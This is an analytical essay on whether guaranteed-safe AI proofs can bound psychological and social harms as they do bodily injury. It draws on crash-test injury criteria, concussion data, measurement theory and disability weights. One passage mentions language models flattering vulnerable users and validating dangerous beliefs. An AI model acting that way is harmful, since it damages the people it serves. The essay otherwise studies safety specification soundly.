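# Can psychological, economic, epistemic and political harms be specified as rigorously as bodily injury?

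## Guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of defining harm

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Any such guarantee needs a precise statement of the effects to avoid, and some effects are far easier to state than others. An engineer can set a limit in newtons on how hard a robot arm may press against a person's chest, then check a design against it. Nobody can yet do the same for the instruction "do not damage this user's mental health", which doesn't specify a quantity to limit, the point at which damage begins, or a way to predict damage from what the system does.

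The name and the common definition come from a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They argue that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They would rather have AI follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

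The British research funder ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has run a programme on these lines since 2024. One aim of its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The second version of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) describes a shift of £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first field of application. The basic form of the guarantee is the same in both versions.

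### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three components. One is the *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states and their probabilities. It need not describe everything. A model for a household robot needs to include the rooms, the people in them and how they move, but not the price of electricity. Where the modellers cannot defend a single probability distribution, the model may return a set of distributions, and the guarantee must hold for every one. They suggest treating human behaviour this way, since a model of people that is both readable and accurate may not be achievable.

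The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification within the world model. In the paper's formal version, the world model is m and the AI system is a policy π, a rule that chooses the next action from past observations and actions. The specification is a function ψ that assigns each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1, for example the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. Because the result is relative to m, a system with a valid proof may still be dangerous if the world model is wrong.

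Without a world model, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. That is enough for some useful properties, such as Dalrymple's example of adversarial robustness, which means roughly that small malicious changes to an input do not upset the output. Proving physical safety requires a world model because injuries happen in the system's surroundings, not in its output. The same holds for a chatbot. A developer could prove that it never prints any phrase on a forbidden list, but this would not show whether a reader comes to harm. A proof about harm would need a world model that includes the reader and a specification of which states of the reader count as harm.

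A *harm predicate* is a condition on the variables of the world model that is true exactly when harm counts as having occurred. Dalrymple's example is a predicate called "Injured", used in a specification that limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Ammann also describes specifications as upper limits on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

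A harm predicate can only refer to variables in the world model. If the model tracks positions, speeds and contact forces, an engineer can use them to define "injured" as a contact force above some value, but not to define "humiliated" or "misled about the election". Adding a variable labeled "distress" helps only if the model also contains a rule for how distress rises and falls with what the system does, and somebody has to find that rule.

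The mathematics places almost no restriction on what the harm is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) represents harm at time t as a single yes-or-no variable, H_t, and bounds the probability that H_t = 1. The setting is a system that holds many candidate theories of the world and weighs them by the evidence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time step and for every input x_t:

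P(H_t = 1 | Z, τ*, x_t) ≤ max over i of [ P(i | Z) · P(H_t = 1 | Z, τ_i, x_t) ] / ( δ · P(i*) )

The left side is the true probability of harm, where τ* is the true theory and Z is the observations so far. The right side is an upper bound on that probability. The probability of harm that each candidate theory τ_i predicts is multiplied by the theory's weight after the evidence, and the largest product (strictly the supremum, since there may be infinitely many theories) is divided by δ times the true theory's initial weight. The inequality does not depend on whether H_t means a broken rib or a depressive episode, but it requires every candidate theory to give a probability for H_t and the true theory to be among the candidates. Theories that predict broken ribs rest on experiments, but it is much less clear what theories that predict depression after months of talking to a chatbot would rest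 on.

A more recent proposal deliberately leaves the definition of harm open. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system trained only to predict, with a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a harmful event H by too much. The designers state H in ordinary language, without a mathematical definition of harm. The predictor considers several interpretations of that statement, and a single interpretation under which the answer is dangerous can push the system towards withholding it. Bengio and colleagues regard choosing the right H as a very difficult normative question and leave it unresolved. They add that H need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. They think a definition that could withstand optimisation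 pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge the difficulty, calling "harm" a vague predicate with edge cases in which people dispute whether someone has been harmed. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs, which is hard when the network is a black box. The paper suggests partial solutions, including a causal definition of harm, measurable proxies for it and a graded list of kinds of specification.

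Bodily injury is also a vague concept. People could argue about whether a bruise is an injury, and Habli (2025) notes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that a surgeon's incision is physical harm that the surgeon intends and the expected benefit may justify. Engineers can still work with the concept, so vagueness alone cannot explain why psychological and social harms are harder to specify.

### Exposure and response

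A better candidate for the difference is knowledge of *dose-response relations*, which toxicology and injury research have and other fields often lack. A dose-response relation is a function that gives the probability or severity of a response at each level of exposure. The *exposure*, or dose, is the measured amount of whatever acts on a person or group, such as the force of a blow, the loudness of a noise in decibels, the number of traumatic events or the hours spent on a service. The *response* is what happens to the person or group as a result, such as a fracture, hearing loss or a change in mood.

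Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that pressing on some part of the body with a force of 100 newtons causes a given injury once in ten thousand times, and 150 newtons once in a hundred. Let r(d) be the probability of injury at force d. The world model predicts how often the robot will press with each force, and averaging r(d) over those forces gives the overall probability of injury from a contact. If r never falls as the force rises, the engineer can instead find the largest force d* at which r(d*) is still tolerable and require the robot never to exceed it. This turns "do not injure anyone" into a limit in newtons, and the verifier only has to prove that the robot stays within it, because the biology was already accounted for in choosing d*. The method assumes that the risk of injury depends on force, and that the people the robot meets are like the people whose data were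 used to estimate r.

Researchers cannot derive the curve relating force to injury from physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. For bodily injury, researchers have made many such observations in decades of experiments linking measured forces to graded injuries.

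The same method is harder to apply to a user's mental health. Bengio and colleagues mention that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree, can hurt psychologically vulnerable users when it validates dangerous beliefs or plans. The mechanism is easy to understand, but the dose is hard to define. One could count hours of conversation, messages that express agreement, or only agreement with false beliefs, but the same count might comfort one user and harm another. The response is just as hard to define, since it could be a diagnosis, a questionnaire score or a decision the user later regrets. Until somebody defines both the dose and the response and finds a stable relation between them, an engineer cannot specify d*.

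The ARIA programme's choice of problems fits this pattern. For early demonstrations, Dalrymple wanted fields with a solid scientific consensus where detailed measurements are not too difficult to make, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann lists epidemiology and macroeconomics as a further frontier, but says that in such fields the verifier may have to check for consistency rather than correctness. A consistent model of an economy could still make wrong predictions about who will lose a job.

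### Measuring, defining and accepting harm

Discussions of whether harm "can be specified" often run together three tasks that can succeed or fail separately.

*Measuring* a harm means finding out how much of it there is and what causes it. These empirical results belong in the world model. *Defining* a harm formally means writing a harm predicate, which states the condition under which the harm counts as having occurred. *Accepting* a harm means deciding how much of it, or how high a probability of it, people will tolerate in return for the system's benefits. In the formal scheme above, that decision fixes the permissible set.

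Defining a harm, measuring it and deciding how much of it to tolerate are separate tasks. A researcher can record users' distress ratings every day for a year without saying which rating amounts to harm. A designer can write down H in a sentence, as Bengio and colleagues allow, when nobody has good data on how often H follows from a given answer. Even with a definition and good data, experiments can't determine what level of harm is tolerable. In the invented robot example, two safety boards might agree on what counts as an injury and on every point of the injury curve. They will still set different limits in newtons if one tolerates an injury in every thousand contacts and the other tolerates one in every hundred thousand.

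Specialists who write about these guarantees agree on this point. Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and calls the acceptability of risk "a complex social notion not a technical one". In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. Bengio and colleagues use a separate threshold to cap the extra risk of H over a whole deployment, and describe that threshold as normatively specified. None of them makes an exception for bodily injury. Disagreement over how much psychological or political harm to tolerate, like disagreement over how many road deaths to tolerate, is therefore not by itself evidence that the harm is hard to specify.

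Bengio and colleagues also treat the choice of H as a normative decision, so values affect both the definition of harm and the threshold for accepting it. Habli goes further and calls risk a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as how people will use a tool. Habli also recounts that safety engineers traditionally used "harm" to mean damage to physical health and then to property, and more recently added psychological health and the environment, while some current writing on AI extends it to discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Separating definition from acceptance is still useful because acceptance is a social choice for every kind of harm, so any difference in rigour between specifying bodily injury and specifying damage to democracy has to come from definition and measurement.

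Views differ on whether psychological, economic, epistemic and political harms can be defined and measured well enough to support a proof, as bodily injury can. One view is that they can be in time. *AI and World Models* (2026) says that society must define measures of safety that cover lasting harm to institutions such as the rule of law and a free press, and refine them over years as it did for automobiles. The opposing view is that these harms lack the stable link between exposure and response on which injury limits rest. A proof would then cover only a proxy for the harm, and guaranteed-safe AI would claim more than its specifications can support.

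## What made bodily injury measurable

Seeing how researchers found a stable link between exposure and response for bodily injury makes it easier to judge whether other harms lack one. For head injury in car crashes, for example, the US road-safety regulator publishes a formula that turns the acceleration of a crash-test dummy's head into a probability of serious injury. Four conditions made this formula possible. Researchers could measure a physical exposure and connect it to a mechanism of injury. They could run repeatable experiments, and they had an agreed scale for grading the results. The curve they fitted to those results also had to hold for people and crashes outside the laboratory.

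### Exposure, experiments and the injury scale

For the head, the exposure is acceleration together with how long it lasts. In the 1950s researchers at Wayne State University blew air onto the exposed membrane around animals' brains. The animals tolerated higher pressures when the exposure was very short, as the review *Towards clinical management of traumatic brain injury* recounts, so a limit on intensity alone would not do. Later work with human cadavers produced the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, which relates tolerable head acceleration to its duration. The Head Injury Criterion, or HIC, combines the two quantities in one number:

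HIC = max over t1 and t2 of (t2 − t1) · [ average of a(t) between t1 and t2 ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity (g), time is in seconds, and the analyst picks the interval that gives the largest result. The HIC15 version limits the interval to at most 15 milliseconds. A steady 74 g for 15 milliseconds and a steady 114 g for 5 milliseconds both give a HIC15 of about 700.

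There is a physical reason why such a number should predict skull fractures. In *A New Biomechanically-Based Criterion for Lateral Skull Fracture*, Vander Vorst, Chan and colleagues (2004) studied blows to the side of the head using cadaver tests and a computer model of the skull. They found that fracture correlated with tensile strain in the bone, and that the average acceleration over the HIC interval was the best predictor of fracture.

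Researchers cannot break living people's skulls to find out how much they can withstand, so they use substitutes. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999), written for the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the weaknesses of each. Volunteers can take part only below the level of injury. Cadavers have no muscle tension or blood pressure. Animals are alive, but researchers have to convert their anatomy and injuries to human scale. Dummies and simulations depend on data from the other methods. Researchers can, however, repeat tests on these substitutes under known conditions. In *Comparison of Head Acceleration Injury Indices in Cadaver Skull Fracture*, Hodgson and Thomas dropped forty cadavers so that their heads struck rigid flat, hemispherical and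 cylindrical surfaces, and measured the acceleration and the force of impact.

The outcome scale is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), published by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). It rates each injury separately at one of six levels, which the reference entry *Abbreviated Injury Scale* names minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and unsurvivable. AAAM's position statement, *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*, calls the scale "consensus derived", meaning experts agreed on the ranking. The scale dates from 1969, and according to *Injury Severity Scoring* later revisions have checked it against survival, so evidence constrains the consensus. "AIS 3+" means an injury of level 3 or higher. In 2013 European officials adopted this cut-off, applied to a patient's worst injury, as their common definition of a serious road injury. The levels are ranks, so adding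 or averaging them raises problems.

### A head-injury curve from start to finish

The curve began with skull fractures. Researchers had data from 54 impacts to the heads of cadavers, some of them drops onto rigid or padded surfaces, others sled tests against windscreens or drops with a helmet on. Hertz, in *A note on the head injury criterion (IHC) as a predictor*, tried several families of curve on the cadaver data. A lognormal curve fitted well, which means treating the logarithm of the HIC at which a skull breaks as normally distributed. In the form that Eppinger and colleagues print, rounded here, it is

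P(skull fracture) = Φ((ln HIC − 6.964) / 0.847)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Φ(0) is one half, so the curve gives a 50% risk when ln HIC equals 6.964, which is a HIC of about 1,057. The divisor 0.847 controls how steeply the risk rises around that point.

A skull fracture counts as AIS 2 or higher. To get a curve for serious injuries, NHTSA extended this one with real-world data on how often brain injuries of different severity occur. The result appears in NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008), which sets out the star ratings for new cars:

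P(AIS 3+) = Φ((ln HIC15 − 7.45231) / 0.73998)

The curve predicts a serious head injury in about 11% of crashes with a HIC15 of 700, the US limit for adult dummies. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.551. Subtracting 7.452 and dividing by 0.740 gives −1.218, and Φ(−1.218) is about 0.11. In a January 2025 test of a Kia K4 for NHTSA, the driver dummy's HIC15 was 374.9, which corresponds to a risk of about 2%.

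Turning the curve into a specification takes one more step. The harm predicate is true when the occupant has a head injury of AIS 3 or higher, and the specification requires the probability of that to be at most p. Since Φ always rises with its argument, an engineer can solve for the exposure:

HIC15 ≤ exp(7.452 + 0.740 · Φ⁻¹(p))

The limit is a HIC15 of about 668 for p = 10%, 510 for 5% and 308 for 1%. This is the robot calculation from the previous section with real numbers instead of invented ones. Requiring every possible crash to stay within the limit would be a *conservative specification*, meaning one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since the average risk could stay below p even if a few rare crashes exceeded the limit.

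NHTSA adopted the limit of 700 from a proposal by carmakers, without first choosing a tolerable p. The older limit was a HIC of 1,000 over intervals of up to 36 milliseconds, and the carmakers proposed 700 over 15 milliseconds, in line with a Canadian standard. Eppinger and colleagues compared the two limits on 295 crash tests and found that 278 either passed both or failed both. They defend the new limit as equally strict for long impacts and stricter for short ones, and report the 31% risk of skull fracture at that limit as a consequence.

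The star ratings do use probabilities directly. NHTSA combines the risks to the head, neck, chest and thigh as though they were independent:

P(joint) = 1 − (1 − P(head)) · (1 − P(neck)) · (1 − P(chest)) · (1 − P(femur))

It then sets the boundary between three and four stars at a joint risk of 15%, because that was the average for drivers in its frontal tests of 2007 and 2008 models. By the same calculation, a car that met the legal limits with a 20% margin would have a risk of 52.1%.

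### Physics and convention in the curve

Among the 54 impacts, the lowest HIC that broke a skull was 450 and the highest that left one intact was 2,351, so no single value separates safe impacts from dangerous ones. The fitted curve gives those two impacts fracture risks of about 16% and 83%. NHTSA prints its curve as a single line, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty. If all 54 impacts had taken place at a HIC of 700 and 31% had broken the skull, a 95% confidence interval for the true risk would run from about 20% to 44%. The actual impacts were spread over HIC values from 175 to 3,400, which would normally leave at least as much uncertainty at any one value.

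Some other limits were based on even less evidence. Eppinger and colleagues trace an existing limit for bending the neck backwards to a single small cadaver, which suffered ligament damage at 47.5 newton-metres. Researchers scaled that value up to 57 newton-metres for an average man. No cadaver suffered an injury from bending forwards, so the researchers set that limit at the largest value they had measured, 190 newton-metres.

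There were almost no data for children, so the limit depended on which tissue the researchers thought mattered. Scaling the adult limit of 1,000 to a one-year-old by head size alone gave 1,344. Using the stiffness of skull bone gave 138, and using the strength of tendon gave about 660. NHTSA set its 15-millisecond limit at 390, using a method that assumed brain tissue gains strength with age in the same way as the Achilles tendon.

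Acceleration, strain and skull fracture are physical facts that a second laboratory can check. Much of the rest is convention. Competent people could have chosen another time window, drawn the line for "serious" injury at AIS 4, or fitted a Weibull curve, which Hertz found about as good as the lognormal.

HIC is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the harm itself. Early researchers noticed that about 80% of concussion patients also had a linear skull fracture, and concluded that the skull's tolerance would effectively give them the brain's. Car safety has relied on that inference for decades.

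The curve for serious injuries has changed as well. In *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk in IIHS Frontal Crash Tests*, Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues use a 1995 NHTSA formula that gives a risk of about a quarter at a HIC15 of 700. If a specification allows a 15% risk, the same HIC15 of 700 would therefore pass on the 2008 curve and fail on the 1995 one.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether such curves hold outside the laboratory. They compared 138 crash tests with real crashes of similar type, in which between 1.3% and 5% of drivers had serious head injuries. Using the 1995 formula, HIC predicted an average risk of 4.1% in tests where 40% of the car's width hit the barrier and 2.5% in tests where 25% did. They also tried BrIC, a newer criterion based on head rotation and on animal experiments, whose results its developers scaled to humans with computer models. BrIC predicted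 27% and 32%, far above the real rates, even though it was designed for brain injury and HIC was derived from skull fractures.

HIC did better, but it predicted more injuries in the wider overlap, whereas real drivers were hurt more often in the narrower one. The agreement between its predicted injury rates and the real ones also depends on the older formula. At the average HIC readings in these tests, 259 and 173, the 2008 curve gives injury risks of only about 0.5% and 0.1%, below the real rates. Some of that gap is expected, because the real crashes include kinds of head injury that HIC was never meant to predict.

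Bodily injury is thus a less exact precedent than a limit printed as a single number suggests. Its advantage lies in how such errors come to light. Mueller and colleagues could count injured drivers and find that one criterion was wrong by a factor of about ten. (Carmakers also design their cars around the tests, which complicates any such comparison.)

### Concussion

Measuring physical exposure has not been enough to specify concussion. Sensors in helmets and mouthguards have recorded hundreds of thousands of blows to living players' heads, far more data than the cadaver tests supplied. Yet *Time Delta Head Impact Frequency* lists proposed thresholds for American football that range from 70 g to 106 g.

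In *Comparison of Head Impact Exposure Between Concussed Football Athletes and Matched Controls*, Stemper, Shah and colleagues (2018) recorded 424,059 head impacts among 511 college players and traced 50 concussions to particular impacts. They used an existing formula to compute the probability of concussion for each of those 50 impacts from the head's linear and rotational acceleration. The probability was below 1% for 28 of them. Players who never had a concussion took 4,589 impacts with higher linear and rotational acceleration than the average concussive impact.

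These numbers don't refute the formula, which gives a risk of about 1 in 27,000 even at zero acceleration. Over 424,059 impacts, that risk alone would add up to about 16 concussions. When light impacts are this common, many of the injuries will come from them. *Rotational Head Kinematics in Football Impacts* likewise fits a smooth curve to 57 concussive and 300,977 other impacts, and the curve reaches a 50% risk of concussion at 6,383 radians per second squared.

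Turning such a curve into a limit creates problems. A rule against every impact with a rated risk of 1% or more would have allowed 28 of the 50 concussions. These are *missed harms*, harms that occur even though the specification is satisfied. The same rule would have forbidden 4,589 impacts that caused no diagnosed concussion.

One explanation is that single impacts are the wrong exposure to measure, and that repeated blows lower a player's tolerance. In some support of this, Stemper and colleagues found that 72% of the concussed players had the heaviest or second-heaviest exposure among teammates in similar positions, either on the day of the injury or over the season so far. *Biomechanical Profiles of Diagnosed Concussions in Rugby Union* (Ward, Tooby and colleagues, 2026) offers mixed evidence from three young professionals, whose peak readings in the matches where they were concussed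 were between 27.6 and 48.4 g. Ward and colleagues conclude that either a single hard impact or an accumulation of lighter ones can cause a concussion, and they suspect accumulation in one player who had no clear concussive impact. But each of the three had played another match with a heavier total load and not been concussed. Three cases can't settle much, but they make it doubtful that total load is the only missing variable.

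People also differ in tolerance. *Development of a Concussion Risk Function for a Youth Population* reports that for most young players with a concussion, the impact that caused it was among the hardest 10% of their own season, even when it looked ordinary in the pooled data. A limit based on this would need each player's impact history, which a designer doesn't have for a stranger.

Whether an injury occurred can also be uncertain. *Analysis of bicycle helmet damage visibility for concussion-threshold impacts* notes that concussion has no universally agreed definition, and many definitions depend on reported symptoms such as headache and nausea. A fracture shows on a scan, but a player who doesn't mention their headache may never be recorded as injured.

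The measurements are still useful. Since 2024, World Rugby has used mouthguard readings as one trigger for taking elite players off for a medical check. *Head Kinematics Associated with Off-Field Head Injury Assessment (HIA1) Events* informed this change. This trigger can tolerate many errors because a doctor then examines the player. A proof has no such examination after it, so its guarantee does not cover any concussion that the limit fails to predict.

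### Which conditions a proof needs

A proof needs an exposure that the world model can predict, but the exposure doesn't have to be physical. The step from p to a limit on HIC15 would work equally well for any other measured quantity with a known, rising risk curve. Knowing the mechanism helps, especially where data are missing, but isn't strictly necessary. For children, NHTSA's researchers had to guess which tissue determined the limit, and the candidates gave limits that differed by a factor of almost ten.

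Controlled experiments are not necessary either. NHTSA used real-world injury data to extend its curve, and the concussion curves come from ordinary play. But researchers do have to rule out a third factor that explains both the exposure and the harm. In a drop test, they largely do this by setting the height themselves. This is harder on a football field. In *Accounting for Variance in Concussion Tolerance Between Individuals*, the concussed players had taken more and harder impacts than physically similar teammates, but they had also taken part in more than four additional days of contact.

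Grading injuries by severity is useful but not necessary. The skull-fracture curve uses only two outcomes, fracture and no fracture, and the harm variable in the previous section's Bayesian bound is also binary. A graded scale lets people tolerate bruises while forbidding fractures, but the proof requires only that independent observers can tell whether the harm occurred. The AIS shows that experts can set a standard for this by agreement, and concussion shows how much uncertainty remains where their agreement is incomplete.

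A verifier can use an upper bound on the risk at each exposure instead of the exact curve, though a loose bound will forbid many harmless actions. Either one must carry over to the people the AI system will actually affect. If the bound holds only for cadavers, the proof doesn't cover living people.

For any other kind of harm, the four conditions become these questions:

1. Can anyone measure the exposure, and can a world model predict how the AI system will change it?
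2. Is there evidence, from experiments or from elsewhere, that changing the exposure changes the harm?
3. Do independent observers agree on whether the harm occurred, and on how severe it was?
4. Does the relation between exposure and harm, or at least an upper bound on it, hold for people and circumstances outside the original data?

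## What a harm scale needs before a bound can be proved

Two 2-newton forces pushing the same way add up to 4 newtons, but two moderate injuries, each coded 2 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), do not add up to a severe one, coded 4. A specification that limits average severity, or lets small harms to many people offset a large harm to a few, therefore relies on arithmetic that the harm scale may not support. One that only forbids harm above a certain level assumes much less about the scale.

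### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Seven years later its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. One member argued that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) replied that measurement is assigning numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce four kinds of scale.

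| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Statistics it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one relabelling | Counts, most common class |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
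| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios, coefficient of variation |

Each scale also permits the statistics in the rows above it. Stevens permits a statistic if it stays valid under the changes in the third column. 20°C looks twice as hot as 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, so the ratio depends on the thermometer. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on both scales, so differences can be compared. On an ordinal scale, even differences are arbitrary, and so are averages.

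Stevens thought most scales psychologists used were ordinal, so strictly speaking nobody should average their scores. He tolerated averaging because it often led to fruitful results. Statisticians have argued about his rules ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply his typology of scales ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis.

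Whether or not averaging ordinal scores is acceptable in everyday statistics, it is harder to justify in a proof. A researcher who finds a pattern in the averages can look for it again in new data. But a verifier that bounds an average of ordinal codes has proved something only about those codes, and someone else could have chosen different ones.

### Adding up injuries

Bodily injury has this problem too. Many crash victims have several injuries, and the designers of the AIS warned against averaging its codes because the relation between them was unknown and "almost certainly non-linear". Baker, O'Neill and colleagues (1974), in *The Injury Severity Score*, looked for a better way to combine them, using 2,128 people whom road crashes in the Baltimore area had put in hospital or killed. Patients with injuries of grades 4 and 3 died at a different rate from patients with grades 5 and 2, although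 both pairs add up to 7. Squaring the codes before adding them worked better. The Injury Severity Score, or ISS, takes the highest code in each of the three worst-injured regions of the body, A, B and C:

ISS = A² + B² + C²

A patient with a torn aorta (5), several broken long bones (4) and bleeding behind the abdominal cavity (3) scores 25 + 16 + 9 = 50. In the Baltimore data, the ISS explained 49% of the variance in mortality, while the highest code alone explained 25%.

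Squaring does not turn ranks into quantities, however. Suppose the designers of the AIS had numbered the five grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Injuries would still be ranked in the same order. A patient with two grade-four injuries would score 32 on either numbering, but a patient with one injury of the fifth grade and one of the second would score 29 on the real numbering and 40 on the invented one. The choice of numerals determines which patient counts as worse off, so the ISS fails Stevens's test.

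The real numbering is supported by its fit to deaths, but that fit has not carried over well. Among Baker and colleagues' patients, 22% died with a single grade 5 injury and 24% with grades 4 and 3, both of which give an ISS of 25. Russell, Halcomb and colleagues (2004), in *Differences in mortality predictions between injury severity score triplets*, found death rates of 20.6% and 0% for the same two combinations among patients at one trauma service between 1995 and 2002. Among their patients with an ISS of 34, 45.2% died with grades 5 and 3, compared with 4.3% with grades 4, 3 and 3.

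The score usually seems to give too little weight to the worst injury. *Different AIS triplets* (Aharonson-Daniel, Giveon and colleagues, 2006) compared 35,827 patients whose scores could arise from two different combinations of injury grades. The odds of dying were 2.3 to 7.4 times higher with the combination that contained the higher grade. But Russell and colleagues also found one clear exception at an ISS of 33, where half the patients with grades 4, 4 and 1 died, against 6.7% of those with grades 5, 2 and 2.

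The score can also reverse the order of two patients who improve by the same amount. In an example from *The injury severity score* (Dehouche, 2022), one patient has grades of 4, 4 and 0, for a score of 32, and another has grades of 5, 2 and 2, for a score of 33. If treatment lowers each patient's worst injury by one grade, the scores become 25 and 24, and the first patient now ranks as more severely injured. Dehouche concludes that the ISS can help a hospital decide whom to treat first but does not measure how the body responds to injury.

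### Is severity a quantity at all?

Doctors can at least check injury scores against deaths, but psychologists usually have no outcome that clear for checking distress scores. This makes it harder to tell whether distress comes in amounts or can only be ranked as more or less.

The psychologist Joel Michell raised this objection against his own field in *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997). Length is a quantity because it has an additive structure, which people can see by laying rods end to end. Whether ability or distress has such a structure is a factual question, and the answer might be no. A questionnaire could rank people correctly by distress even if distress had no structure that made the gap between scores of 10 and 15 equal to the gap between 15 and 20. Michell argued that psychologists had assumed the attributes they studied were quantities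 and gone straight to building tests. Stevens's definition made this easier because it counts any consistent rule for assigning numerals as measurement of some kind.

Nobody can lay one person's distress end to end with another's, but an additive structure can show itself in other ways. Duncan Luce and John Tukey described one in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964). Suppose that distress depends on how hostile a set of messages is and on how many of them a person receives. Researchers don't need to say how bad any combination is, only which of two combinations is worse. Let a, b and c be levels of hostility and x, y and z numbers of messages. If the two factors add up, the judgments must satisfy a condition called double cancellation:

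if (a, y) is at least as bad as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as bad as (c, y), then (a, z) is at least as bad as (c, x).

If harm is the sum of a contribution f from hostility and a contribution g from the number of messages, the first two statements become f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). Adding them and cancelling f(b) and g(y) gives the third, f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x). Luce and Tukey proved a converse. If an ordering satisfies double cancellation and some further conditions, such as that a change in one factor can always match a change in the other, then suitable functions f and g exist, and both are interval scales with a common unit.

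An ordering can therefore yield a quantity, and the claim that it does is testable. Michell accepts conjoint measurement as the right sort of test but complains that psychologists seldom run it. The test is demanding because double cancellation needs at least three levels of each factor, and people's judgments are noisy enough to break the condition by chance. Even injury data can be insufficient for the test. In the Baltimore deaths, as Dehouche reprints them, the ranking of the two worst injuries by mortality is the same whether or not the patient also has a third injury of grade 3. That agrees with an additive structure, but two levels of the third injury are too few to check double cancellation.

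The history of the thermometer offers a more hopeful precedent. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that early thermometer makers faced. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set them to agree, but disagreed in between.

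In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault improved the measurement of temperature without a theory of it, by testing which kind of thermometer agreed best with others of its own kind. Mercury thermometers differed according to the glass, while air thermometers gave nearly the same readings however he filled them. Over the following decades, Kelvin's work on thermodynamics explained why gases had been the better choice. Measurement can therefore improve before anyone can justify it, which is a fair answer to the demand that psychologists prove their attributes are quantitative before measuring anything. But the comparison supports a measure of distress only if that measure passes a similarly strict test of agreement along its whole scale, as Regnault's air thermometers did.

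### Fractures and depression on one scale

The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares health losses worldwide, is the most ambitious attempt to put bodily and mental harm on a common scale. It adds years of life lost to early death to years lived in poor health, after multiplying the latter by a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death). Its 1996 weights came from a small group of health professionals. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed the public to produce a new set, which they reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*.

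Each respondent read brief descriptions of two imaginary people, in plain language, and said which of them was healthier. The method turns disagreement into distance. When almost everyone picks the same person, the two conditions must be far apart, and when opinion divides evenly, they must be close. In a probit model, the probability that a respondent judges condition i to be worse than condition j is

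P(i worse than j) = Φ(b_i − b_j)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b is the position of a condition on the scale. If 69% of people judge one condition worse, it lies 0.5 units above the other, and if 84% do, it lies a full unit above. Fitting all the answers together places every condition on one line, but the line has no zero and no natural unit. To fix both, the researchers used another type of question, in which respondents compared the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness.

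*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added four European surveys, for a total of 60,890 respondents. A severe episode of depression received a weight of 0.658 and a mild one 0.145. A broken hip in the short term received 0.258 and a broken forearm 0.028. On this scale, a month of severe depression counts as much as about two and a half months with a newly broken hip. Concussion received a slightly higher weight (0.110) than a fractured skull (0.071), though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

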